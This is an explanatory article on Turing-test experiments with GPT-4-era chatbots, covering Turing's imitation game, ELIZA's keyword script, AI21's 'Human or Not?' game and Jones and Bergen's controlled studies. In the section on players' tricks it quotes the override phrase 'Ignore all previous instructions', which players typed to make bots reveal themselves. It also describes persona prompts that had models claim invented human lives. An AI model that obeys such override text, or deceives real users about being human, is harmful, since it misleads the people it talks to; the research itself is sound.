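# Turing-Test Results for GPT-4-Era Chatbots and the ELIZA-Effect Objection

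## What is a Turing test, and what is the ELIZA effect?

In a Turing test, a person converses by text with a hidden partner and then judges whether it is human, or converses with two and judges which one is. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the test as the "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), to replace the question "Can machines think?". Between 2023 and 2026, researchers ran versions of it on chatbots that use OpenAI's language model GPT-4 or one of its successors, and several reported that people often took the machine for a human. Skeptics replied that people have credited simple programs with minds since the 1960s, when users confided in ELIZA, a chatbot that relied on little more than a list of keywords. This habit is now called the "ELIZA effect". If it explains the recent results, they mostly show how readily people attribute minds to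 machines.

### The game of 1950

Turing began with a parlour game played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex, and all three communicate in typed messages so that tone of voice doesn't reveal who is who. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y and must decide at the end which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for example, he might describe long shingled strands. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, though, because the man can type the same thing.

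Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would now "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He replaced the original question, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", partly because using ordinary usage to settle what "machine" and "think" mean would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he found absurd. He also favored the new question because typed answers separate a player's intellectual abilities from their appearance and voice, while the interrogator can still raise almost any subject.

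In his sample questions, Turing asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the imagined respondent gives the sum as 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he argues that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. So from the start the game rewarded seeming human, even when that meant giving a wrong answer.

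The rules of the test vary within Turing's 1950 paper, in which Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four different pairings of players. The machine first replaces the man and plays against a woman, so read literally, it has to imitate a woman. Some pages later, its opponent is a man. Modern experiments generally ignore sex and have a machine and a person both claim to be human. Gonçalves takes the changing details as a sign that Turing was composing a thought experiment. He adds that Turing wanted a machine that had learned from experience, without special coaching for the game, and concludes that nobody has yet run a real Turing test.

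*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same pages set out a protocol that experimenters should follow exactly. Turing's text gives some support to each side. He wrote that his question concerned "imaginable computers", not the ones working at the time. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and then doing the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he never meant anyone to try it.

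### Turing's criterion and his forecast

Readers of Turing's paper often confuse his criterion with another statement in it. The criterion compares two error rates. Let *m* be the share of games in which the interrogator wrongly picks the machine, and *h* the share in which the interrogator wrongly picks the man in the man–woman game. The machine does well enough if *m* is at least as large as *h*. Turing set no fixed percentage or time limit for this comparison.

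Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In the notation above, that is *m* ≥ 0.30.

A machine can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. If men fool the interrogator in 45% of games, a machine that does so in 30% fulfills the forecast but falls well short of the criterion. If men succeed in only 20% of games, a machine that succeeds in 25% meets the criterion but not the forecast.

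Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves suggests that the 30% figure was a rough way to quantify this cultural change. People nevertheless came to treat it as a pass mark, most famously in 2014, when the organisers of an event declared that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin and colleagues regard this use of the figure as a plain misreading, and Turing's 1950 text supports them on this point.

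### Two forms of the test, three bars for a pass

In a three-party test, as in Turing's 1950 game, the interrogator, or judge, talks to one human and one machine at once and must pick the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single hidden partner and says whether it is human or machine. In both forms, a hidden partner is called a witness, a word Turing used for the players being questioned.

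The two-party form also goes back to Turing. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces the idea to a 1948 report, in which a weak chess player faces either another weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that an operator works through by hand, and has to tell which it is. Turing said he had done a version of this experiment. In 1950 he pointed out that oral examiners already play the game without player B to find out whether a student understands a subject or has merely memorised it. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he described a jury that questions one contestant, human or machine, and said the jurors should not be experts on machines.

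The form of the test affects what a score means. In a two-party test, the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of games in which interrogators judge a witness to be human. An interrogator who readily answers "human" raises the pass rate of every witness. A three-party test prevents this because the interrogator must choose exactly one witness as the human. Its measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine over the real person.

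People who announce a pass have used three different bars:

- **30%.** This is Turing's forecast turned into a threshold. It is the weakest of them, since interrogators who are right in 70% of games are still telling people and machines apart much better than chance would.
- **50%.** An interrogator who tosses a coin reaches this figure, so a machine at 50% has reduced the interrogator to guessing, at least in a three-party test. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered its silver medal for fooling half the judges.
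- **Parity with humans.** The machine must do as well as a person would in the same seat.

In a three-party test, a 50% pass rate is the same as parity with humans, because interrogators who pick the machine in half the games pick the human in the other half. In a two-party test, the two can differ widely. If interrogators correctly recognise real people in 70% of games, a machine with a 50% pass rate is still 20 percentage points short of parity. Parity is therefore the standard to use for two-party results.

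The meaning of "parity" depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Most experimenters compare it with people who are being themselves, but Turing compared it with a man pretending to be a woman, who may well do worse than an honest witness. Temtsin and colleagues insist on Turing's comparison and note that he specified neither 50% nor 70% as a benchmark.

### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the program in *ELIZA* (1966). Users typed a sentence at a typewriter connected to a shared computer and waited for it to type a reply. All of the program's conversational content came from a separate file, the script, which listed keywords and rules for turning a sentence with a given keyword into a reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who followed Carl Rogers and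 turned patients' statements into questions. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by then held about 50 words.

He used the remark "You are very helpful" as an example. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in the dictionary. It finds the keyword "you" and immediately replaces it with "I", because a reply has to swap the pronouns. The text now reads "I are very helpful".

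The keyword has an ordered list of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. The first template, (0 I REMIND YOU OF 0), where 0 stands for any number of words, does not fit. The next, (0 I ARE 0), fits and yields four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful". This template has its own list of reassembly rules, the first of which is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4). The program replaces the 4 with the fourth part, without ever using the meaning of "helpful", and the typewriter prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

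A few refinements made the replies less mechanical. ELIZA used the reassembly rules in turn, so the next "you are" sentence would get "Does it please you to believe I am…". It also ranked keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", so the reply can be "Who in particular are you thinking of", which sounds far more perceptive than an echo.

The script had stock phrases, such as "Please go on", and a small memory for answering sentences without a keyword. The end of the conversation that Weizenbaum printed shows the memory in use. A young woman who has been talking about her father's fears types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The program had stored a reworded copy of an early sentence containing "my", and it printed the copy because "Bullies" contained no keyword. The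 reply reads like a therapist drawing a connection across the whole session.

Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist deliberately. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with any knowledge and insight they then attribute to their partner.

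### Weizenbaum's account of the users, and the name

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he called this a striking form of Turing's test. He did not say how many subjects there were or what he had told them beforehand, but he did ask what experimental design would make the test more rigorous. He concluded that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and he saw some danger in this because people increasingly had to decide how far to trust computer output.

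Weizenbaum's emphasis was different ten years later in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, quote the passage in which he recalls being startled at how quickly and deeply people became "emotionally involved with the computer". In his best-known example, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, started a conversation with it and then asked him to leave the room. He wrote in the same book of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

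The term "ELIZA effect" covers two separate observations. The subjects in 1966 mistook the program for a person. The secretary knew it was a program but still treated it as a confidant. Only the first observation resembles a failed identification in a Turing test.

The term "ELIZA effect" is newer than the ELIZA program. Boing Boing's *Eliza* (2011), summarising a history by Jimmy Maher, credits the term to the sociologist Sherry Turkle. She certainly helped to spread it, but it is less certain that she was the first to use it. The usual definition comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In a 1995 preface, cited in Dillon's *'The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers'* (2019), he described a susceptibility to "read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. His simplest example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU".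 Below, the ELIZA effect means the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because it answers in human-like words.

Historians have since become wary of the anecdotes. Natale (2018), in *If software is narrative*, argues that ELIZA became the centre of competing stories that went well beyond how the program worked. The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history* calls the standard version of the story a "Frankensteinian tale", in which an inventor recoils from his creation. The secretary has left little trace. Berry and Ciston belong to a project that has been trying since 2021 to identify who typed the conversation Weizenbaum published.

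The story also varies between tellings. Seton Hill University reproduces a version by the chatbot developer Richard Wallace in which the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs of everyone's conversations. She could reasonably be angry about that loss of privacy without having any delusion about the machine. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has objected to the anecdote on similar grounds, saying that it presents a need for somewhere to put one's feelings as stupidity. Turkle observed in *The Second Self* (1984) that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, which suggests that they were keeping up an illusion they could see through. These accounts don't disprove the ELIZA effect, but the original evidence for it is a handful of Weizenbaum's recollections.

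The chatbots in the recent tests run on large language models, not scripts of this kind. A large language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Its developers tune these values on enormous quantities of text until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The model then writes by predicting one piece of text after another. A prompt is the text the model receives before it writes. Experimenters often use a persona prompt, which gives the model a character and a style of chatting.

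## What happened when the public played against chatbots online?

The first large tests of the new chatbots were games that anyone with a web browser could play. In mid-April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched a game called "Human or Not?". AI21 Labs eventually counted more than 15 million conversations by over two million people. The company's white paper, *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023), covers the first month, when more than 1.5 million people played.

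### "Human or Not?"

The site connected each player with either another player or a bot for two minutes. The partners took turns, with 20 seconds and at most 100 characters for each message, so each side usually sent four or five. Then the player guessed whether the partner was human. This was a two-party test without a fixed interrogator. When two people were paired, both were judging, and both could use their messages to prove that they were human or, for fun, to pretend that they weren't. AI21 Labs never told players what their partner had guessed because it didn't want to reward people for imitating bots, but many did so anyway.

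The bots ran on AI21's own language model, Jurassic-2, as well as GPT-4 and a model from Cohere. Each had a prompt that gave it a persona. Maria was a sassy 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who never used capital letters, made mistakes in English and was bad at maths. Adan claimed to be the other player, visiting from the future to warn of a danger he refused to name. Moses wanted company on his journey to the promised land. The developers also gave bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and programmed some to leave the chat if the other player said something offensive.

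Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% of the time when it was a bot, so bots passed as human 40% of the time. That pass rate was above the 30% bar, below the 50% bar and 33 percentage points below parity with humans.

Jannai and colleagues pointed out that 68% is just under the 70% in Turing's forecast, although they conceded that Turing had allowed five minutes. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 68% is an average over human and machine partners, so it depends on how often the site supplied each. For the 73% for human partners and the 60% for machines to average 68%, roughly three in five partners must have been human. With an even split, the same players would have scored 66.5%. The 60% figure also pools every model and every character, including Moses, so it is not a score for GPT-4 alone.

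### The tricks players tried

Most players drew on what they had seen ChatGPT do badly or refuse to do. They asked for help with something illegal, or typed "Ignore all previous instructions," hoping the bot would obey. They asked about yesterday's weather and the latest TikTok dance. Some asked their partner to spell a word backwards or name its third letter. This was hard for language models of the time because they process text as tokens, usually whole words or parts of words, rather than individual letters. Others switched languages. The developers had told the bots to play people who spoke only English, but a bot sometimes gave a fitting answer to a message in another language while denying that it understood the message.

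Because the game produced so many conversations, Jannai and colleagues could estimate how often players who used a given trick were right:

| What the player did | Right about humans | Right about bots |
|---|---|---|
| All games | 73% | 60% |
| Used rude or vulgar language | 76.2% | 63.6% |
| Asked for things that AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% |
| Talked about social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% |
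| Was overly polite | 80.9% | 52.2% |
| Used phrases typical of AI | 80.5% | 54.6% |

Rudeness and forbidden requests were the only tactics associated with more accurate guesses about both humans and bots. Players who brought up trends did better with humans but worse with bots, as would be expected if they had simply become more likely to answer "human". Polite players were about eight points more accurate with humans and about eight points less accurate with bots. These results don't prove that rudeness helps, because players chose their own tactics and the rude ones may have been more suspicious or more practised to begin with.

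Personal questions were popular but barely helped players spot bots. In 650,000 conversations about relationships and 400,000 about opinions and preferences, players recognised bots at almost exactly the usual rate of 60%, since the bots had invented life stories. Typing errors misled people. In 26,000 conversations where someone commented on spelling, players recognised bots only 54.7% of the time, probably because they took the bots' deliberate mistakes as a sign of a human. Players who discussed geopolitical conflicts did better, recognising the bot in 68% of games, though this figure comes from only 2,500 conversations.

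Players also took rudeness as a sign that their partner was human. They recognised rude human partners as human 86.7% of the time, and those who made forbidden requests 85.1% of the time. The same assumption helped vulgar bots, which players identified as bots only 52.1% of the time. To show they were human, some players mentioned the colour of the screen or the seconds left on the timer, reasoning that a program receiving only text couldn't know about either.

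Some human players pretended to be bots, and variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in messages written by humans. This could have made the human score unreliable, because someone imitating a bot isn't a fair sample of how human people seem. But the imitations mostly failed, and partners still judged these players human 75.3% of the time, slightly more often than average. The players most often mistaken for bots reused replies they had received from real bots in earlier games. The pretending also helped real bots pass as human, because when a bot wrote something that made no sense, people often concluded that it was a human doing a bad impression of a bot.

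### The turingtest.live study

Later in 2023, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego opened their own game at turingtest.live. Their paper, *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), lists three faults in AI21's design. The two-minute limit left little time for difficult questions. Players had to show that they were human while judging whether their partner was. And the game had no baseline, a weaker program to compare the bots with, so the bots may have passed because players weren't paying attention. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, since careless players would have judged bots human about as often as people, and the two pass rates were 33 points apart. But without a baseline, nobody could tell how much of the bots' 40% pass rate a bad imitation would also have achieved.

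In each game at turingtest.live, one player interrogated a single witness for up to five minutes. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the interrogator could stop early and give a verdict, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Jones and Bergen told human witnesses to convince the interrogator that they were human. The machine witnesses ran on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and weaker model, with ELIZA and its therapist script as the baseline. Players waited about as long for a machine as for a person, so that the delay wouldn't reveal whether the witness was human.

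Over the course of the study, they tried 45 combinations of model and prompt. Giving each an equal number of games would have wasted most players on witnesses that fooled nobody, so the site favored whatever was working. Before a machine game, it drew a random number for each witness *i*:

*xᵢ* ~ Beta(*αᵢ*, *βᵢ*)

Here *αᵢ* and *βᵢ* are the witness's past wins and losses, weighted by how confident the interrogators were, and the witness with the highest draw played next. A witness with 40 wins and 60 losses nearly always draws a number between 0.3 and 0.5. One with 4 wins and 6 losses has the same average, but its draws range from about 0.15 to 0.7, so it still gets to play in case its early results were bad luck. As the records grow, strong witnesses play most of the games and weak ones drop out, which leaves the weak ones with rough scores. In the first version of the paper, the worst GPT-4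 prompt's 6% pass rate came from one win in 17 games.

By the time of the revised paper in 2024, players had completed 6,845 games, of which Jones and Bergen analysed 4,730. They excluded 11 because the interrogator knew the witness personally. They excluded the other 2,104, almost a third of all games, because each came after a run of machine witnesses. When only one person was on the site, that person could play only against machines, and after several in a row, players assumed that the next witness would be a machine too.

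That filter can't have removed the suspicion entirely. In the first version, only 260 of the 1,405 games left after filtering had a human witness, so an interrogator who always answered "machine" would have been right more than four times in five. A player who sensed this had good reason to distrust every witness, which would lower the pass rates of both humans and machines.

These are the pass rates in the first version and in the one that Jones and Bergen (2024) published at a conference under the same title, with the number of games in brackets where it matters most:

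| Witness | First version (2023) | Published version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 63% (260) | 66% |
| Best GPT-4 prompt | 41% (79) | 49.7% (855) |
| ELIZA | 27% (60) | 22% |
| Best GPT-3.5 prompt | 14% (21) | 20% |
| Worst GPT-4 prompt | 6% (17) | 6% |

In the published version, the best GPT-4 witness had a pass rate within a fraction of a point of 50%, 16 points below the human witnesses. Whether it "passed" depends on the standard chosen, and it did not pass if the standard is parity with humans. One set of instructions for GPT-4 fooled half the interrogators and another fooled almost none, so a pass rate describes a model together with its prompt. ELIZA, a nearly sixty-year-old program, had a higher pass rate than every GPT-3.5 witness.

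People who cite this study give either 41% or 49.7%, and each figure is correct for its version. The later version analysed more than three times as many games and had 45 machine witnesses instead of 25. Jones and Bergen had written in 2023 that much better prompts very likely existed, and they looked for them by reading transcripts and verdicts and rewriting the instructions. They also fixed technical giveaways. The early witnesses received the time only in Coordinated Universal Time and often converted it wrongly, so players could expose them by asking for the local time. Later witnesses received the time in the city where they supposedly lived. The rise from 41% to 49.7% therefore probably reflects better preparation of the machine more than any change in the players. ELIZA's drop from 27% to 22% could be chance, because the first figure came from 60 games and could easily have been ten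 points off.

In the first version, Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4 one of the persona prompts that AI21 had published. It passed in only 19% of 42 games, whereas the bots in "Human or Not?" had passed in 40%. AI21 used many characters, and this one may have been below average, but the gap is consistent with five minutes with a dedicated interrogator being a much harder test than two minutes with someone who is busy trying to prove they are human.

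### The Turing Game: two humans against one machine

A third game, *The Turing Game*, gave the human players a different task. It opened to the public at the Ars Electronica Festival in Austria in September 2024, and Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues reported more results in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Two people and one chatbot share a single chat with no time limit. Each person tries to work out which of the other two is the machine, and the two win only if both are right. Since each person wants the other to recognise them, they can cooperate, and the chatbot has to follow a three-way conversation without giving itself away.

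Humans won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, compared with the 25% expected if both humans in a game had guessed at random. A lost game contains one or two wrong verdicts, so between 76% and 88% of the individual verdicts in these games were right. That is well above the 68% in "Human or Not?". The team concluded that language models couldn't yet hold their own in a group discussion.

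Across all games, humans won 48%, machines won 15%, and a human gave up in about a quarter, which leaves about 12% unaccounted for. If people gave up mainly when they couldn't tell, the 76% overstates how well they did. Most players were in Austria, and the experiment used just three chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how the best available model with the best available prompt would have done.

Lewandowski and colleagues found that human players of the Turing Game won more often as games got longer, up to about three minutes. Accuracy reached 80% after two to three minutes, or 15 to 20 messages. Chats in "Human or Not?" ended after two minutes and eight to ten messages, when Turing Game players were often still undecided. Turing Game players chose when to stop, so this pattern doesn't prove that extra time improves verdicts, but it is consistent with the poor performance of AI21's prompt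 at turingtest.live.

Players' skill also mattered. The team calculated a second score for the chatbots, using only games in which both humans had won more games than they had lost, and giving the most weight to the strongest pairs. Under this score, the success rate of the chatbot AllTalker fell from 25% to 12%. The number of games was small, but there are evidently large differences between judges that an average over all players doesn't show.

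Researchers have kept using the format. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), players listened to recorded conversations and judged whether one of the speakers was a machine. The game had collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 people by September 2025. Players couldn't ask their own questions, which removes much of what makes a Turing test hard for the machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) instead put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which every person and model was both judge and witness. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

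### What open games are good for, and what spoils them

Open games are a cheap and nearly ideal way to find out what a language model can do with good instructions. No laboratory would pay for 650,000 conversations about relationships to find out whether asking about them helps, and few would pay to test 45 witnesses when most of them turn out to be hopeless. The public plays for free, and the developers can correct a prompt in the evening and see the next day whether it does better.

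A public online game is much less suited to estimating how often people in general would be fooled. A sample of 1.5 million removes almost all random error but does not reduce bias. AI21's players were people with internet access who could chat in English and liked this kind of game. Jones and Bergen recruited through their own social media posts, so men in their twenties and thirties with postgraduate degrees and an interest in language models were probably overrepresented. Such people might be harder to fool than average, but too few others played to test this.

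Players and witnesses at turingtest.live earned nothing, so they had little reason to try, and some human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun. Jones and Bergen thought this made humans look worse than they are and machines look better, since interrogators who know about such pranks will excuse a machine's odd replies as a human joking.

Repeat play is a bigger worry for "Human or Not?" than for turingtest.live. AI21 Labs required no registration and set no limit on games, and players averaged about seven guesses each in the first month. A few people may have played hundreds of games, all of which would count in the totals. At turingtest.live, half of the players in the first version played only once, and Jones and Bergen found no sign that people improved with practice. Of the 855 games behind the 49.7% figure, 709 were the interrogator's first, so repeat players can't have had much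 influence on it.

Jones and Bergen singled out the prompt that scored 49.7% because it was winning, and the best of many scores is usually partly luck. If all 45 witnesses had a true pass rate of 40% and played 80 games each, the top scorer would typically reach about 52% by chance. This prompt played 855 games, which greatly reduces the problem by narrowing the margin of error to about three points. But the researchers had also adapted the prompt to one website's visitors, using those visitors' verdicts. Jones and Bergen said in 2023 that convincing evidence of a pass would require researchers to choose the systems and criteria in advance, sample participants at random and correct for the number of comparisons. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) tried a lightly edited version of the prompt on paid participants who had not found the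 game by themselves. It scored 54%, so luck is not a good explanation for the prompt's success.

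## Did the result hold in controlled experiments?

Players in the public games had chosen to take part, and the developers had tuned the bots using those players' verdicts. Jones and Bergen later ran experiments without these weaknesses. They recruited people who had not sought out the game, randomly assigned them to witnesses, and pre-registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. In the first of these experiments, GPT-4 was judged human 50% of the time, less often than real people were. In a later three-party test, interrogators picked GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model, over the real human in 73% of games.

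### The two-party experiment of 2024

For the first experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and offered $2.50 for about ten minutes. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group served as human witnesses, who had to convince an interrogator that they were human. Each of the other four groups questioned one kind of witness: a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Everyone played a single game of up to five minutes, so nobody could learn from earlier games or count twice in the results. Jones and Bergen excluded 32 people who had used the website before and 7 who quit before the witness had written anything, which left 402 games.

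Both language models used the best prompt from the public game, lightly edited. Jones and Bergen delayed each machine reply so that timing wouldn't expose the machines. The delay was one second, plus about 0.3 seconds per character of the reply to imitate typing, 0.03 seconds per character of the previous message to imitate reading, and a random pause to imitate thinking. A 30-character answer to a 50-character question therefore took about 11.5 seconds, plus the random pause. The chat window showed the same typing animation for every witness. Assignment was random, except that an interrogator who was due to meet a human but found nobody free after about 105 seconds got a machine instead. This depended on how busy the site was, so it probably didn't skew the comparison much.

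| Witness | Games | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 101 | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 101 | 50% |
| ELIZA | 100 | 22% |

Jones and Bergen pre-registered five hypotheses. They predicted that interrogators would do no better than chance with GPT-4 while still recognising ELIZA as a machine, that humans would beat GPT-4, and that GPT-4 would beat ELIZA. All three predictions held. They also predicted that GPT-4 would beat GPT-3.5 and that interrogators who knew more about language models would be more accurate, but neither prediction held.

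GPT-4's 54% pass rate was not significantly different from 50%, but it was significantly below the 67% for humans. (Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.) The claim in the paper's title that people "cannot distinguish" GPT-4 from a human is therefore too strong. If they couldn't, the two pass rates would be the same. Given an equal mix of humans and GPT-4, these interrogators would have been right about 67% of the humans and 46% of the machines, or 56.5% overall, which is poor but better than guessing.

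The result for GPT-3.5 was more surprising. Its pass rate was 50%, whereas Jones and Bergen had reported only 20% for its best witness in the published version of the public-game study. That rise is too large to attribute to chance. The refined prompt or the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 may explain it, but the experiment can't separate their effects. It also provides little evidence about which model was the better imitator, because with about 100 games each, the results are compatible with GPT-4 being anywhere from 10 points worse to 18 points better.

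Jones and Bergen, with co-authors Ishika Rathi and Sydney Taylor, published the study at a conference in 2025 and added a replication with undergraduates. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model using the same persona prompt, was judged human in 77% of games, compared with 71% for human witnesses. It was the first machine in this series of studies to match humans.

### Why a score of 50% is hard to interpret

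Ordinary significance tests provide poor support for the claim that interrogators did "no better than chance," because it is a claim that a difference is absent. These tests measure how surprising the data would be if the true pass rate were 50%. Surprising data are evidence against that rate, but unsurprising data don't confirm it, because a score near 50% can have several causes. The machine may be as convincing as the score suggests, the interrogators may have clicked at random, or the experiment may have been too small to reveal a real difference.

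With only 100 games, any pass rate from 41% to 59% would have counted as not significantly different from 50%, so GPT-4 could have met that part of the criterion by fooling just 41 interrogators.

Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to rule out random clicking, since someone who clicks without reading will call ELIZA human as often as GPT-4. They decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass only if interrogators failed to identify it as a machine and succeeded in identifying ELIZA as one. Interrogators judged ELIZA human 22% of the time (margin of error 15% to 31%), well below chance, so enough of them were paying attention to recognize a bad imitation.

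ELIZA's 22% pass rate also gives a rough upper limit on how many interrogators were guessing. If some interrogators guessed at random and everyone else recognized ELIZA as a machine, the guessers would have judged it human half the time, so about 44% of interrogators would have been guessing. The share was lower if some of those who judged ELIZA human had reasons for doing so, as many did in the later experiments.

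Jones and Bergen also argued that interrogators were not just guessing because those who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average. This is weaker evidence, since people can feel sure of a verdict that is no better than a guess. More confident interrogators were more accurate when the witness was ELIZA, but less so for the two language models, and they were less accurate when the witness was human.

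An experiment that can detect ELIZA's 28-point shortfall may easily miss one of 8 points, so the ELIZA check doesn't solve the problem of sample size. To show that a pass rate is close to 50%, researchers would have to choose a range in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and collect enough data to show that the true rate lies inside it. Even for a machine with a true rate of exactly 50%, they would need roughly 850 games to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Each witness in Jones and Bergen's controlled experiments played fewer than half that many.

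*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model system built to imitate one of the paper's own authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Friends and colleagues tried to tell the two apart and correctly picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the system competed against a friend impersonating the author, and interrogators picked the system as the author in 7. Neither score differs significantly from chance. But with only 20 rounds, even 14 correct answers (70%) wouldn't have, so the test could have missed a real ability to tell the author from the system. Wellyanto and colleagues call both figures suggestive and don't claim that the system passed.

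Most of these difficulties don't apply to a score significantly above 50%. Random clicking pulls every score towards 50%, so it can't explain a score of 70%, and a small number of games makes a real difference harder to detect. In a two-party test, however, interrogators who readily answer "human" can still produce such a score, so GPT-4o's 77% is hard to interpret without comparing it to the 71% for real people.

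### One human and one machine at once

Jones and Bergen switched to the three-party form for their next experiments and first reported the results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* in March 2025. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026 and added an experiment with longer conversations.

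Jones and Bergen argued that the three-party form should be harder for machines because the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person, while a two-party interrogator has only an idea of how people behave. A three-party interrogator also knows that exactly one witness is human. In the two-party experiment of 2024, interrogators answered "human" in about 48% of games although three quarters of the interrogators were talking to a machine, perhaps because they assumed even odds. Jones and Bergen also cited earlier three-party tests of older language models, in which interrogators had identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

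The scoring alone makes a large difference. Imagine an interrogator who judges each witness separately, picks the one who seems human, and tosses a coin if both do or neither does. If *p*ₘ is the machine's pass rate in a two-party test and *p*ₕ is the pass rate of humans, the machine's win rate in a three-party test would be:

50% + (*p*ₘ − *p*ₕ) / 2

GPT-4's 54% and the humans' 67% in the two-party test give a predicted win rate of 43.5% for GPT-4 in the three-party test. So a machine that clears the 50% bar in the two-party test could be expected to miss it in the three-party test. For ELIZA, the formula predicts 27.5%, and ELIZA won 27.4% of its three-party games with Prolific workers. The match is this close partly by luck, because ELIZA played only 73 of those games, but the result gives no sign that seeing both witnesses side by side made ELIZA easier to catch. The idea that direct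 comparison helps interrogators is plausible but unproven, because no language model played both forms with the same prompt and the same kind of participants.

The three-party form also has a drawback, because the machine's score depends on the human witness it is compared with. A witness who gives short, bored answers makes the machine look better. Jones and Bergen gave this in 2024 as a reason for preferring the two-party form.

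The new experiments included 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who received course credit, and then 158 Prolific workers, who were paid. The students were about 21 years old on average and the Prolific workers about 39. Each participant played up to eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, in random order. The interrogator questioned both witnesses for five minutes on a split screen, with a separate chat on each side. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and neither witness could see the other's chat. Participants never learned whether their verdicts were right, so they had little chance to improve by trial and error.

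The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, ELIZA and LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two prompts each. The persona prompt described an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The short prompt contained only the rules of the game, recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human. GPT-4o had only the short prompt this time, which is why it scored so far below the 77% it had reached with a persona. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona and the two main models in a separate trial of five prompts and seven language models, so they were again testing their choice on new people.

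In their four rounds as interrogator, participants were due to meet GPT-4.5 with the persona once, LLaMa with the persona once, one of the two without a persona, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. No interrogator could therefore contribute more than one verdict to the score of either persona witness. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The table gives the win rates, with the number of games in brackets:

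| Machine witness | Students | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50% in both groups. This is the strongest result in the controlled experiments because it shows a difference from chance, rather than a failure to find one. If some interrogators were guessing, the others must have picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the overall rate of 73%.

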